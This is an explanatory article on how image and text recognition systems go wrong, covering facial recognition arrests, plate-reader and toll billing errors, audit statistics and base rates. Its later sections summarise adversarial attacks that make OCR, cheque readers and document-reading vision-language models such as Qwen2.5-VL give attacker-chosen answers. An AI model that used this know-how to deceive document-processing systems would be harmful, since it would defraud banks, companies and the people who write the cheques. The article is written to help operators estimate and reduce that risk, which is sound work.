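The district's remedy is mainly training. It will remind staff what the alerts mean and have administrators contact a senior safety official if they are worried, while the police will remind school officers about after-hours procedures. Smith could have learned of the cancellation by calling that official. A stronger remedy would be to withhold alerts from principals until someone had validated them, but in this case that would have taken about two minutes, which is a serious delay if the gun is real. The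 district could instead keep sending alerts immediately, require each principal to acknowledge the cancellation, and phone anyone who doesn't.

The same software prompted another false alarm in November 2025 at Parkville High School, in the same county, according to Hoodline (2025), which relays a local television report.

### A stolen-car alert with one wrong digit

In 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 on Denise Green's license plate as a 7, and the resulting number belonged to a wanted vehicle. Officers stopped her, pointed guns at her, made her kneel and handcuffed her before they discovered the mistake. A federal appeals court considered her case in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014).

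The officers in the patrol car had asked a dispatcher to check the number, and the dispatcher confirmed that it belonged to a wanted vehicle. This check used the same misread number, so it could not reveal whether Green's car carried that number. The wanted vehicle was a grey truck and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus, so comparing the two would have exposed the error. An officer could also have read her plate before making the stop. The court decided that a jury should judge whether the officers had acted reasonably.

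### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

Facial recognition software compares the face in one picture with a collection of other pictures and returns the closest matches. A match may be a stranger who looks similar, so police are supposed to treat it as a lead and look for other evidence.

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, became a suspect in a series of bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota, after a facial recognition search pointed to her. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar case and ran the photograph on a suspect's fake ID through Clearview AI, a service with billions of photographs from the internet. They shared the result with Fargo's detectives.

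The detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance pictures from the banks, as police chief Dave Zibolski admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). This mattered, he explained, because the person using a fake ID may not be the person in its photograph. At best, the search could have identified the face on the card. If the fraudster had used a picture of Lipps, the software's label was correct and the detectives drew the wrong conclusion. If the picture showed someone who only resembled her, the label was wrong as well.

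A judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and officers arrested Lipps on 14 July. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that she spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. The match does not explain all of that time, because Tennessee was also resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter, according to Lipps's own legal complaint as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). In North Dakota she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

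Bank records eventually led to her release by showing that she was in Tennessee, roughly 1,200 miles away, at the time of the crimes. The prosecutor's office told the Fargo detective about the evidence on 12 December, and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges on 23 December. Lipps left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest. She says she had lost her home and car. The dismissal allows prosecutors to file the charges again. In March 2026, Zibolski declined to apologise to her personally because the investigation was still open.

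West Fargo's police had the same match but charged nobody because they did not have enough evidence. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Lipps's lawsuit also alleges that a West Fargo investigator considered her as a suspect and declined to seek a warrant. If so, West Fargo's police made no arrest from the search result that led to Lipps spending more than five months in jail, because they required more evidence beyond the match than Fargo's police did.

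In September 2026, Lipps sued Fargo and the detective who requested the warrant for $10 million. She alleges that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance video and that no bank witness had identified her. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* adds that both West Fargo and the state prohibit officers from relying on a face match alone, according to the complaint. No court has ruled on these claims, and the city declined to comment.

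Fargo's police have since stopped using results from West Fargo's system and will instead send pictures to a state centre with trained staff. A commander will review all facial recognition identifications every month. Training may help, but the state centre's software can also return a lookalike, so detectives still need evidence that the person was near the crime. The department also had no easy way to learn that someone was in custody on one of its warrants, and it is considering checking the jail's list of new arrivals daily. This could shorten a wrongful detention, because a detective could interview the suspect sooner, but it would not prevent the arrest.

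### Robert Williams and the new rules in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a poor surveillance image to his driving licence photograph, and a security contractor had then picked him out of a set of photographs. The contractor had not witnessed the theft and had seen only the surveillance video, so the choice added little independent evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and a person comparing his photograph with the same video was likely to notice the resemblance too.

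Williams sued, and in 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because a witness picked that person from a photo lineup based directly on a match. They must first have independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review earlier cases where it had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

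The ACLU of Georgia, part of the civil liberties organisation that represented Williams, counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches. Its list includes Lipps's arrest and another in August 2025. The count covers only cases that became public, so it doesn't show what share of matches are wrong.

### Two shoppers at Sainsbury's

Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, uses a face-matching service called Facewatch to alert staff when someone with a record of theft or violence enters a shop. On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold was waiting at a self-checkout in East Dulwich, London, when two managers refused to serve him because of an incident "earlier in the week". LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch* reports that the company apologised and blamed human error.

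The companies say the alert was correct but concerned someone else. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos* notes that an alert can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, so managers may be looking for a person who has already left. Arnold, however, says he looked back from the entrance and saw his face ringed in red on a monitor. The ring could mark a match or any face the camera had detected. The picture attached to the alert would show whose face triggered it.

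Warren Rajah had a similar experience at another London branch in January. Facewatch later confirmed that he was not in its database, and Sainsbury's again blamed its staff. His absence from the database does not by itself rule out a software error, because the software can falsely match a person who isn't in the database to someone who is.

Facewatch claims 99.98% accuracy. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*, this figure covers the company's algorithms and human check, but not what shop staff do with an alert. Facewatch sent British retailers 297,433 alerts in the first half of 2026. If 0.02% of those were wrong, that is about 60 in six months, plus an unknown number of correct alerts that staff applied to the wrong customer. Sainsbury's has suspended the system in East Dulwich and promised more training there, but still plans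 to expand from more than 55 shops to more than 200 by the end of the year.

### Time to correct the error

| Case | Was the label wrong? | How people responded | Time available for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Yes, repeatedly | The employee was not watching the road | 5.6 seconds from first detection to impact |
| Kenwood | Yes | The principal reported an alert that reviewers had cancelled | 17 minutes from the cancellation to the arrival of police |
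| Green | Yes, by one digit | Officers treated the alert as proof | Until officers stopped her car |
| Williams | Yes | Police treated the match as proof | Months between the search and the arrest |
| Lipps | Unclear | Detectives treated the match as proof, according to her lawsuit | 13 days from warrant to arrest, then 163 days in custody |
| Arnold | Disputed | Managers took him for the person in the alert | Until the managers approached him |

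People did not check more carefully when they had more time. Kenwood's reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, while Fargo's detectives did not obtain the bank records in the almost two weeks between the warrant and the arrest. Fargo's procedure did not require them to look again. A deadline would have forced them to, such as a rule that detectives must confirm where a suspect was at the time of the crime before requesting a warrant in another state.

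In a car, a rule that relies on a person to act may be too slow. When Uber's system recognised the emergency, even an attentive employee would have had little more than a second to react, so the automatic brake, which Uber had turned off, was the best remaining safeguard.

More accurate recognition would have helped Allen, Green and Williams, and probably the woman in Tempe, but it might not have helped Lipps. If the fake ID did carry her photograph, even a perfect system would have returned her name, and the detectives would still have had no evidence that she had been in North Dakota.

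## Measuring how often the system is wrong and what the errors cost

BGR's *How Often Are Toll Cameras Wrong?* cites a Washington State study for the claim that plate readers are more than 95% accurate, and concludes that toll cameras are wrong up to 5% of the time. An operator needs to know how often it acts on a wrong label and what those actions cost, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure either.

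It is unclear what the 95% measures. If it refers to single characters, and errors in different characters are independent, the chance of reading all seven characters of a plate correctly is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If it refers to whole plates, one reading in 20 is wrong, but human reviewers may correct many of those before a bill goes out. It could also refer to how often the camera takes a usable picture. The Washington State Transportation Commission's *Advanced Transportation Technologies Study* (2024) lists "95% image capture accuracy" as a requirement for new equipment. The study compared vendors with its requirements using the vendors' websites, a questionnaire, interviews and personal experience, then recommended a pilot to assess accuracy, among other things.

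### Disputed bills on Colorado's E-470

E-470, a Colorado toll road, sends plate readings that score below 94% to human reviewers. It processed more than 11 million transactions from January to August 2026, and KOAA reports that 0.29% of them, or about 32,000, ended in a dispute or a dismissal.

Like FasTrak's dispute figure, this is not an error rate, partly because some of the bills were correct. Westword's *E-470 Expanding Even as Drivers Complain About Toll Bills* (2022) describes a driver whose $139 bill included only $25 in tolls. The rest was late fees, which had built up because E-470's address for him lacked his apartment number. He got the fees removed, but nothing suggests a camera had misread his plate.

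The 0.29% also leaves out errors that nobody disputes. Denver7's *Denver man gets toll charges for broken down car* reports that Jeff Mar was billed for a trip in a car that would not start. After hours on hold, he decided to pay, then saw two more charges online. E-470 admitted that it had misread a plate and refunded him, but if the first charge had been the only one, its records would probably show a paid bill and no dispute. Drivers also don't dispute bills they should have received but didn't. The E-470 Public Highway Authority's *Quarterly Dashboard Report* (2026) classes about 6% of gross toll revenue in 2025 as "unbillable", although it does not break down the reasons.

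Even the number of transactions to measure the disputes against is uncertain. E-470 recorded about 108 million transactions in 2025 and billed 24.8 million of them by plate. At that pace, it would record about 72 million transactions in eight months and bill 16.5 million of them by plate. Neither number is close to 11 million. The 32,000 disputes and dismissals would be 0.19% of the plate tolls or 0.04% of all transactions.

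E-470's own figures for the accuracy of its plate readings are 98%, which it gave Denver7 in about 2021, and over 99%, which Westword reported in 2022. An error rate of 1% on 11 million transactions would mean 110,000 errors, more than three times the number of disputes and dismissals. The difference may arise because reviewers correct most errors before a bill goes out, or because most people who receive a wrong bill pay it. Finding out would require checking transactions that nobody complained about.

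### Auditing a random sample

The operator should draw the sample at random from finished transactions, after any manual review and the decision whether to bill, so that the audit measures the whole process instead of the software alone. A sample chosen for other reasons can reveal a fault but can't show how common it is. For example, auditors from the Maryland Department of Legislative Services looked into a three-week spike in which 4,465 customers were charged 7,813 tolls. They examined images for 37 "judgmentally selected" tolls and concluded that the state should have dismissed 25, or 68%. Because the auditors didn't choose those tolls at random, that percentage can't be applied to all 7,813. The case concerned how drivers had mounted their transponders, but the same limit applies to plate readings.

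People then label the images without seeing the software's answer, because someone who knows that the software read an 8 is more likely to see an 8 in a blurred image. Two people should label each image separately, with "unreadable" as an allowed answer, and a third should settle any disagreement. At 30 seconds an image, labelling 3,000 images twice takes 50 hours.

The labels must include everything that determines who gets the bill. In Maine and Illinois, that includes the plate type, and Maine issues more than 60 types. Under the Maine Turnpike Authority's *Request for Qualifications for Automatic License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Solution*, a reading is wrong if the number, the state or the plate type is wrong.

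A sample without errors does not prove that the system makes none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen transactions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an operator checks 3,000 transactions and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, E-470's 11 million transactions would still include 11,000 errors. To lower the limit to 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 transactions without an error.

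The limit rises quickly with the number of errors, to about 4.7/*n* with one error and 7.8/*n* with three. Three errors in 3,000 therefore give a best estimate of 0.1% and an upper limit of 0.26%. At that upper limit, 11 million transactions would include about 28,000 errors.

The Maine Turnpike Authority's *ALPR Scope of Work* requires at least 90% of unobstructed plates to score at or above the threshold, with an error rate of no more than 0.5%. The authority planned to test competing vendors on at least 1,000 transactions labelled by its own staff. A test of 1,000 transactions can identify a poor system, but it is barely large enough to confirm that a system meets the error requirement. About 900 readings would pass the threshold. If none were wrong, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.33%, which meets the requirement, but a single error would raise it to 0.53%.

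At such low error rates, the labellers' own mistakes also matter. If they misread one plate in 1,000, they create about three false disagreements in a sample of 3,000, so someone should recheck every disagreement against all the images of that trip. A person and the software may make the same mistake on an ambiguous picture. Comparing the car in the picture with the make and colour registered for that plate can reveal some of these shared mistakes.

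### The cost of each kind of error

Two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. To take account of this, an operator can calculate an expected cost. Let *f*ᵢⱼ be how often the system gives the label *j* to something whose true label is *i*, and let *c*ᵢⱼ be the cost each time. Then:

expected cost = Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ × *c*ᵢⱼ

Millions of plate numbers would produce too many pairs to list, so a toll road has to group the pairs by what happens next. The table shows a hypothetical road with a $4 toll.

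| True label | Assigned label | Frequency per 100,000 | Cost each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's number | The same number | 99,500 | $0 | $0 |
| The car's number | A number that nobody holds | 400 | $4 | $1,600 |
| The car's number | Another driver's number | 100 | $21 | $2,100 |

When nobody holds the misread plate number, the road loses the toll. When somebody does, that person receives a wrong bill, which costs $21 on average. Half of the recipients dispute the bill, which costs $20 in their time and the staff's time, plus the $4 toll that the road never collects. Another 40% pay the $4 without noticing. The other 10% ignore the bill and eventually pay $74, because E-470 adds a late fee, collection fee, civil penalty and court fee totaling $70. The average is 0.5 × $24 + 0.4 × $4 + 0.1 × $74 = $21. Wrong bills are a quarter as common as lost tolls but cost more in total.

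If a software update reduced the unassigned numbers from 400 to 300 but increased the wrong bills from 100 to 180, accuracy would improve slightly, from 99.50% to 99.52%, while the expected cost would rise from $3,700 to $4,980. A contract that sets only a maximum error rate would reward this update. Maine's contract has the same weakness. In its example of a $60,000 annual contract, an error rate of 0.6% instead of 0.5% costs the vendor $500 for the month, whether the additional errors are wrong bills or unassigned numbers.

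The result also depends on whose losses the operator counts. When the wrong person pays a $4 toll, the operator still receives $4, so if it counted only its own losses, silent errors would appear to cost nothing.

An average can also hide rare but severe cases. Sofastaii, in *E-ZPass license plate reader incorrectly sends bill to wrong driver*, describes a Maryland driver who could not renew her car's registration because of someone else's tolls. She supposedly owed $1,481, including $1,175 in civil penalties, which is as much as 70 average wrong bills in the example. Blocked registrations should have their own row in the table that includes the cost of the time without a usable car.

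### Checking the confidence scores

E-470's threshold of 94% is the lowest score at which it bills automatically, not the share of those bills that are correct. Even if its scores are well calibrated, a 6% error rate applies only to readings that score exactly 94%, and readings with higher scores are wrong less often. With calibrated scores, an operator could predict how many errors it will make. For example, it should expect three among 1,000 readings with an average score of 99.7%.

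To check calibration, the operator groups the audited readings by score and calculates how many in each group are right. Out of 800 audited readings that scored between 94% and 95%, about 756 should be correct. If only 720 are, the true accuracy for this group is about 90%, give or take two percentage points, and the software makes almost twice as many errors in it as the scores imply. A simple random sample may contain few readings near the threshold, so the operator can draw extra ones from that range, as long as it gives them less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

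A plate reader's confidence scores can be useful without being calibrated. Maine defines its confidence level as a number that rises with the likelihood that the reading is correct, and asks for a threshold that accepts at least 90% of plates with at most 0.5% errors. To meet that requirement, the scores only need to rank readings by how likely they are to be correct. But without calibration, thresholds from different systems are not comparable. According to The Spokesman-Review, Washington State in 2015 billed automatically when its scanner's confidence was above 90%, but that does not show that its rule was looser than E-470's.

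### Difficult characters and new plates

Software that is well calibrated on average can still make repeated errors that affect someone like Jilian Parker, who kept receiving notices for another driver's trips. An operator can find such cases by counting how often the software confuses each pair of characters.

In Colorado, plate readers can confuse D, O and zero. SlashGear's *This One Change Made Colorado Plates A Problem For Traffic Cameras* traces the problem to 2018, when the state stopped separating letters from digits. An O and a zero could then appear on the same side of the plate, so position was less help in telling them apart, and some plate readers had not been adjusted. One woman received a speeding ticket for a car whose plate had an O where hers has a D.

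An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate on plates with easily misread characters. If 10% of plates contain such characters and the software misreads 1.5% of those plates but only 0.06% of the others, the overall error rate is about 0.2%. A random sample of 3,000 plates would include only about 300 of the difficult ones, so the operator should label more of them separately.

Error rates also need to be broken down by operating conditions. Maine requires monthly results for each plaza, lane, plate type and issuing state or province, which would show if one camera was out of focus. Its error rate excludes plates that are bent, missing or covered by snow, dirt or a bicycle rack. This is fair to the vendor, which doesn't control the condition of the plates, but the authority also needs to know how the system handles those plates in winter. Washington State's proposed pilot would have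 tested identification at different times of day and in varying traffic and weather.

An audit is valid only for the kinds of images it included, as Pennsylvania's slashed zero showed, so a new plate design, camera or light needs a new sample. If 2% of cars carry a new plate, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 60 of them, and even if the software reads all 60 correctly, the upper limit on the error rate for that design is almost 5%. A separate sample of 1,000 new plates without an error would lower it to 0.3%. Maine requires software updates for new plates and at least every quarter. After each update, the operator can also rerun the old labelled images to check whether the software has become worse at reading them.

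### Why most alarms can be false

A system that looks for something rare can have a low false positive rate and still produce mostly false alarms. One example is Queensland's roadside camera system, which looks for drivers who are using a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. In 2024, its software made 208.4 million assessments and sent 2.7 million to human reviewers at the vendor, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). The reviewers passed 137,000 potential offences to the state's revenue office, which issued 114,000 fines, including some that it later withdrew.

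Out of every million assessments, the software flagged about 12,960. The vendor's reviewers kept about 660 of these, or 5%, and rejected the other 12,300. If every rejection was a false positive, the software wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the innocent cases. But because nearly all the cases were innocent, even that low rate produced far more wrong flags than correct ones.

Halving the false positive rate would still leave 90% of the flags false. If the offences were ten times as common and the false positive rate stayed at 1.2%, about 35% of the flags would be right. To estimate how many flags are right, an operator therefore also needs to know how common the target is in the images it receives.

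Queensland's numbers are an imperfect measure of the software's errors. The auditors explain that the high number of reviews lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves, so many of the false flags are partly deliberate. A reviewer may also reject a real offence because the picture is unclear. The figures also don't show how many offences the software missed among the 205.7 million assessments it did not send for review. To estimate that, people would have to label a random sample of those assessments. The sample would have to be large because offences among them should be very rare.

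If the cameras had issued fines automatically, about 2.6 million would have been for cases that the vendor's reviewers rejected.

### Who measured the published figures

Vendors tend to publish the lowest error rates. BGR reports that Inex, which makes plate readers, claims its cameras can achieve false positive rates below 0.05%. That is a hundredth of the 5% error rate that the same article derives from the Washington study, although the two figures may not count the same thing. To support its claim with 95% confidence, Inex would need about 6,000 randomly chosen readings with no errors. A buyer can ask whether Inex has those readings and who labelled them.

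Public bodies also repeat figures they have not measured. In the speech *The long and winding road*, Britain's surveillance camera commissioner said he had heard people quote an accuracy above 97%. He calculated that this would still allow 750,000 to 1.2 million misreadings a day by the national police camera network. A later commissioner's *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* applies 97% to a larger number of readings and arrives at up to 2.4 million errors a day. Both calculations show that a system with a high accuracy rate can still make many errors, but neither is evidence that the true error rate is 3%.

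Washington State's estimate was far lower. In 2015 an official told The Spokesman-Review that the state billed the wrong plate for about 0.001% of the vehicles its machines read. With 35 million toll transactions a year, that would be about 350 wrong bills. If the official counted only reported errors, the figure leaves out the errors nobody reported, as E-470's disputes do. The older totals that BGR cites, such as the 194,000 toll tickets that Florida reversed in 2015 and 2016 because of misread plates, are also counts of corrections, so they show only the minimum number of errors.

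The Queensland figures are better evidence because people examined 2.7 million cases and an independent auditor published the results. But the first reviewers worked for the company that owns the software. Two people at the revenue office then checked each potential offence, but did not see the flags the company had rejected. The transport department audits the software's results against human assessments every week, which gives it a way to check the vendor's work.

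Maine's plan for choosing a vendor makes it harder for companies to present their products as better than they are. The authority selects images that represent its normal traffic, its staff label them, and every company invited to the demonstration processes the same files.

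## Working out what an attacker could gain

To estimate the errors that someone might cause deliberately, an operator has to ask who would profit from which wrong label, what that person can submit, what feedback they get, how often they can try, and whether anyone could trace them. An audit of random transactions can't measure these errors.

Most wrong labels benefit nobody. A driver profits from almost any misreading of their own plate, because the bill then goes elsewhere. Someone who deposits a cheque profits only if the software reads a larger amount, and a shopper only if the camera identifies the item as a cheaper product. An altered road sign could injure people, but it seldom earns anyone money. Researchers call an attack untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. Targeted attacks are usually harder, so working out which errors an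 attacker could profit from also helps to show how difficult the fraud would be.

The answers for four typical systems might look like this:

| System | Profitable wrong label | What the person controls | Feedback | Attempts | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll camera | Any other plate number | The plate | A bill or no bill, weeks later | One per trip | A photograph of the car |
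| Self-checkout camera | A cheaper product | How the item looks | The price on the screen, at once | Several per visit | Shop video and a payment card |
| Cheque deposit by phone | A larger amount | The cheque and its picture | The amount accepted, or a rejection | As many as the bank allows | The account that receives the money |
| Invoice reader | A larger sum or another account | The whole document | A payment or a query | One per invoice | The account that receives the money |

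An operator may not see all of an attacker's attempts. Someone with a private copy of the software can test thousands of images without sending any to the operator, whose logs will then show only the final attempt. Researchers distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's internal settings, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only what the software returns. An operator can learn little from a success rate without knowing which kind of access the attacker had.

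### Early attacks on text recognition

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, made a white-box attack on Tesseract, a widely used free OCR program. For 120 pairs of words that look similar but have opposite meanings, such as "hire" and "fire", they slightly altered an image of one word so that Tesseract would read the other. In most of the 16 fonts they tried, this worked on more than 90% of the words. They also altered an image of an email about a dinner on Tuesday, May 19. Tesseract read the date as Thursday, May 21, and the length of a visit as 50 minutes instead of five.

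The altered images did not fool the other OCR programs tested. One of these, OCRopus, first turns every pixel pure black or pure white, which removes almost all of the faint grey changes. Alterations also had to be much stronger to survive printing and scanning, and Tesseract tended to reject images with that much noise, though it did read one printed "superiority" as "inferiority".

Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, hid their changes inside a watermark, which readers of official documents are used to ignoring. In a white-box attack on a Chinese OCR network, the basic version produced the chosen misreading in 60.8% of 158 sentences. They then ran the same images through Tesseract, which they had not used to prepare the images. Tesseract produced the chosen misreading in 19.0% of cases but made some error in 88.0%. An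 ordinary watermark caused errors in about 17%.

The 88% would matter to an attacker who wants a document to be unreadable, and the 19% to one who wants the software to read a particular number. Chen and Xu's examples included a driving licence number, in which the software misread two characters, and the revenue figures in a listed company's annual report.

### The cheque study

Cheque readers seemed better protected. They typically convert the picture to pure black and white, as OCRopus does, so an attacker can't hide a change in a slightly different shade of grey. A cheque also states its amount twice, in digits and in words.

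*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial cheque-reading software licensed from suppliers to major US banks. The software has one reader for the digits and another for the words. It flags a cheque if the two amounts differ or if either reader has low confidence, so an attacker has to make both readers produce the same wrong amount with enough confidence. This was a black-box attack, but the software's output included confidence scores.

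The attack worked on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. If those cheques were a random sample of the ones the software could normally read, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 25%. In the best-known example, both readers misread a $401 cheque as $701, each with at least 80% confidence.

The researchers count a success as high-confidence if both readers give the wrong amount a score of at least 50%. They report that 76.5% of the successes met this standard. That can't be right for a total of 19, because 76.5% of 19 is about 14.5 cheques. They may have used a different total, since 13 out of 17 would give 76.5%. The 50% standard is also low, and a bank with a threshold like E-470's 94% might have stopped many of these cheques.

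For the high-confidence successes, the attack changed an average of 11.77 pixels in the digits and 14.85 in the words, on cheque images 1,000 pixels wide. It took an average of 1,615 queries (images submitted to the software) to mislead the digit reader and 8,757 to mislead the word reader, or more than 10,000 for a single cheque.

The same researchers succeeded almost every time against several networks that read single handwritten characters. Their much lower success rate on cheques suggests that the second reader helped, although the commercial software also differed in other ways. Still, requiring two readers to agree protects less well against an attacker who steers both towards the same amount than against accidental errors.

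The researchers also couldn't choose just any amount. Each reader reports only a few likely amounts, and the correct amount may be the only one on both lists. The target had to be an amount that both readers could be made to accept, which in practice meant one that looked like the real amount. In the other published examples, a $562 cheque was read as $862, a $72 cheque as $92 and a $2 cheque as $3, which would have gained the attacker $300, $20 and $1.

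All six researchers were affiliated with Robust Intelligence, a company that sold protection for AI systems and so had an interest in showing that the threat was real. Balkanski and colleagues released the study as a preprint, and no independent replication or public reply from the software's vendors appears to exist. *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples* (2021) lists cheque scanners among the possible targets of a simpler kind of image tampering, but only as a warning about what might work. The 17.1% is best read as a historical result for the software that banks could buy in 2020. It shows that such an attack was possible, but not how a bank's present system would perform.

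### Why the confidence scores mattered

Suppose a small change to a $401 cheque lowers the software's confidence in the correct amount from 0.99 to 0.97. The software still reads $401, so an attacker who sees only the amount learns nothing, but one who also sees the score learns that the change helped. Over thousands of queries, the attacker can use the scores to decide what to change next instead of guessing.

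An operator can therefore make an attack harder, though not impossible, by hiding confidence scores from people who submit images. labsix's *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* describes an attack on Google's image recognition service that used scores, and a method that needs only the final label. Label-only methods generally take more queries, so hiding the scores works best together with a limit on attempts.

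A bank's customer would normally see only whether the app had accepted the cheque and for how much. If the app allowed ten attempts a day, 10,372 queries would take almost three years, and the bank would have plenty of time to notice a customer who kept sending nearly identical pictures of one cheque.

That limit would not have stopped Balkanski and colleagues, who had licensed the software and could query it without going through a bank. Part of a bank's risk therefore depends on its vendor, which decides who can license the software and whether trial versions return scores. When negotiating its contract, a bank can ask about both, and about whether the vendor checks for customers who submit thousands of versions of the same image.

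An attacker's private copy may differ from the bank's system, which could run a different version or use a stricter threshold. Song and Shmatikov found that an image that works on one system can fail on another.

### What a misread cheque would be worth

With a success rate of 17.1% and a gain of $300, the expected gain is 0.171 × $300, or about $51 for each cheque the attacker prepares. To turn this into a profit, an operator can use:

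expected profit = *p* × *w* × *g* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the altered cheque works, *w* is the chance of withdrawing the extra money before anyone corrects the error, *g* is the gain and *c* is the cost of the attempt. If the bank or the person who wrote the cheque catches half of the errors in time, the $51 falls to about $26 before subtracting *c*.

The $300 is also a high estimate, because it is the largest gain among the four published examples, which average $155. At that average, the expected gain would be about $27 even if nobody caught the error. Balkanski and colleagues describe the cost per query as significant but don't give a price. If every attempt took 10,372 queries, a price of half a cent per query would use up the entire $51.

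An attacker with a private copy would at least know which cheques had worked. They would deposit about 17 out of 100 and throw the rest away. The bank would see no failed attempts, so there would be no rise in rejected deposits to warn it.

Successful deposits would leave a trail. The cheque would still be written for $401, but the person who wrote it would see $701 leave their account. The extra $300 would go to an account in somebody's name, although that name may be stolen. To steal $30,000 in steps of $300, the attacker would need 100 successful deposits and about 584 prepared cheques, and each deposit could lead someone to complain.

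The expected gain depends on the size of the cheque. If the same swap of a 4 for a 7 worked on a cheque for $40,100, the gain would be $30,000 and the expected gain about $5,100. The study does not show that it would work, but a bank that estimates its risk from $401 cheques should make sure its system doesn't accept much larger ones under the same rules.

### Fraud that leaves the reading correct

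A thief can avoid nearly all of this work by altering the cheque itself instead of trying to make the software misread it. *Washed Away*, an LSU Law Review article, describes a common pattern. A bank customer writes a cheque to pay a bill, and a thief intercepts it, alters it with chemicals, deposits it at another bank and withdraws the money once it clears. The software may read the altered cheque perfectly. The thief doesn't need to have a copy of the software or query it, and isn't limited to amounts that look like the original.

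The bank that paid the cheque then demands the money back from the bank that accepted the deposit. Who bears the loss can depend on whether the cheque counts as altered or counterfeit. A cheque whose paper original is correct and whose image alone was altered might be hard to place in either category.

Thieves who exploit cheque deposits by phone typically manipulate other people into depositing fraudulent cheques, according to ABA Banking Journal (2023). Balkanski and colleagues cite $1.3 billion in US losses from cheque fraud in 2018 as a reason to worry about their attack. That figure measures what thieves were already making from cheque fraud, and is not evidence that any of them had misled the software.

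Fraud against face recognition can work the same way. In 2022, US federal prosecutors charged a New Jersey man with claiming Californian unemployment benefits in other people's names. They said he had passed identity checks by the company ID.me using fake driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs. These checks compare a new picture of the applicant with the one on the licence. Both pictures showed the same man, so "same person" was the correct label, but the name on the licence was false.

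A thief who uses a false number plate, as BP suspected in the Whanganui petrol theft, doesn't need the system to misread it either. A copied plate works even better than a doctored one, because its number certainly belongs to someone.

Insurers face the same problem with photos of damage. Allianz's British business warned in 2024 about claims in which people had edited damage into ordinary photos of vehicles. Software that finds a dent in such a photo is correct, since the photo does show one. A more accurate detector would, if anything, approve the claim with more confidence. The insurer has to find out whether the car itself is dented, for example by inspecting the car or asking for a live video.

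No court, bank or government agency appears to have publicly confirmed a theft that relied on pixel-level changes to an image, but such thefts could be mistaken for accidents. If a bank credited $701 for a $401 cheque, it would probably record an ordinary misreading and correct the amount unless someone examined the image closely. Such thefts are probably still rare, because the expected gain is low and easier methods are available. An operator with a limited budget should usually deal with false documents, plates and photographs first.

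### Invoices and other documents

An invoice is a more attractive target than a cheque because the sender designs the whole page, the sums can be large, and a company may pay the same supplier every month.

*Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions about a picture of a document without a separate OCR step. The tests used 1,000 real documents from a collection of invoices, with five questions for each. The attack was white-box, and the researchers also knew the exact question the system would ask. A real attacker could know this too, because an automated invoice system may ask the same question every time.

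Faint changes across the whole page forced one chosen answer in nearly 100% of cases on a model called Pix2Struct and in just under 80% on another called Donut. Changes confined to a small square in the corner, where a logo or stamp might go, still worked in nearly 100% of cases on Pix2Struct but in less than 20% on Donut. Other answers about the same document mostly stayed the same, so a quick look at the remaining fields might not have revealed the tampering.

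Forcing several answers at once was harder. With two chosen answers, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero against Donut and declined more gradually against Pix2Struct. A company would therefore be harder to fool if it read the total, the tax and the individual items and checked that they add up.

The researchers forced the models to answer with phrases such as "No Answer" and "Try later". They say the method extends to any text, including amounts of money, but they did not measure how often it would work for a chosen amount. Both models are also small and were not very accurate on these documents even before the attack. On a scale where 100 means every answer matches the correct one, Pix2Struct scored about 51 and Donut about 41.

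*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on two larger open models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. The attack printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across each page and changed only the pixels inside those letters. The test covered 1,285 pages and 5,349 questions. Of the questions each model had answered correctly on the clean pages, the attack made Qwen2.5-VL fail on 96.81% and InternVL2.5 on 71.93%. An ordinary watermark in the same place caused failures on only 4.01% and 8.90%, respectively.

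Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text readable on about 98% of the altered pages, compared with 99% of the clean pages. An employee who glanced at such a document would probably notice nothing wrong.

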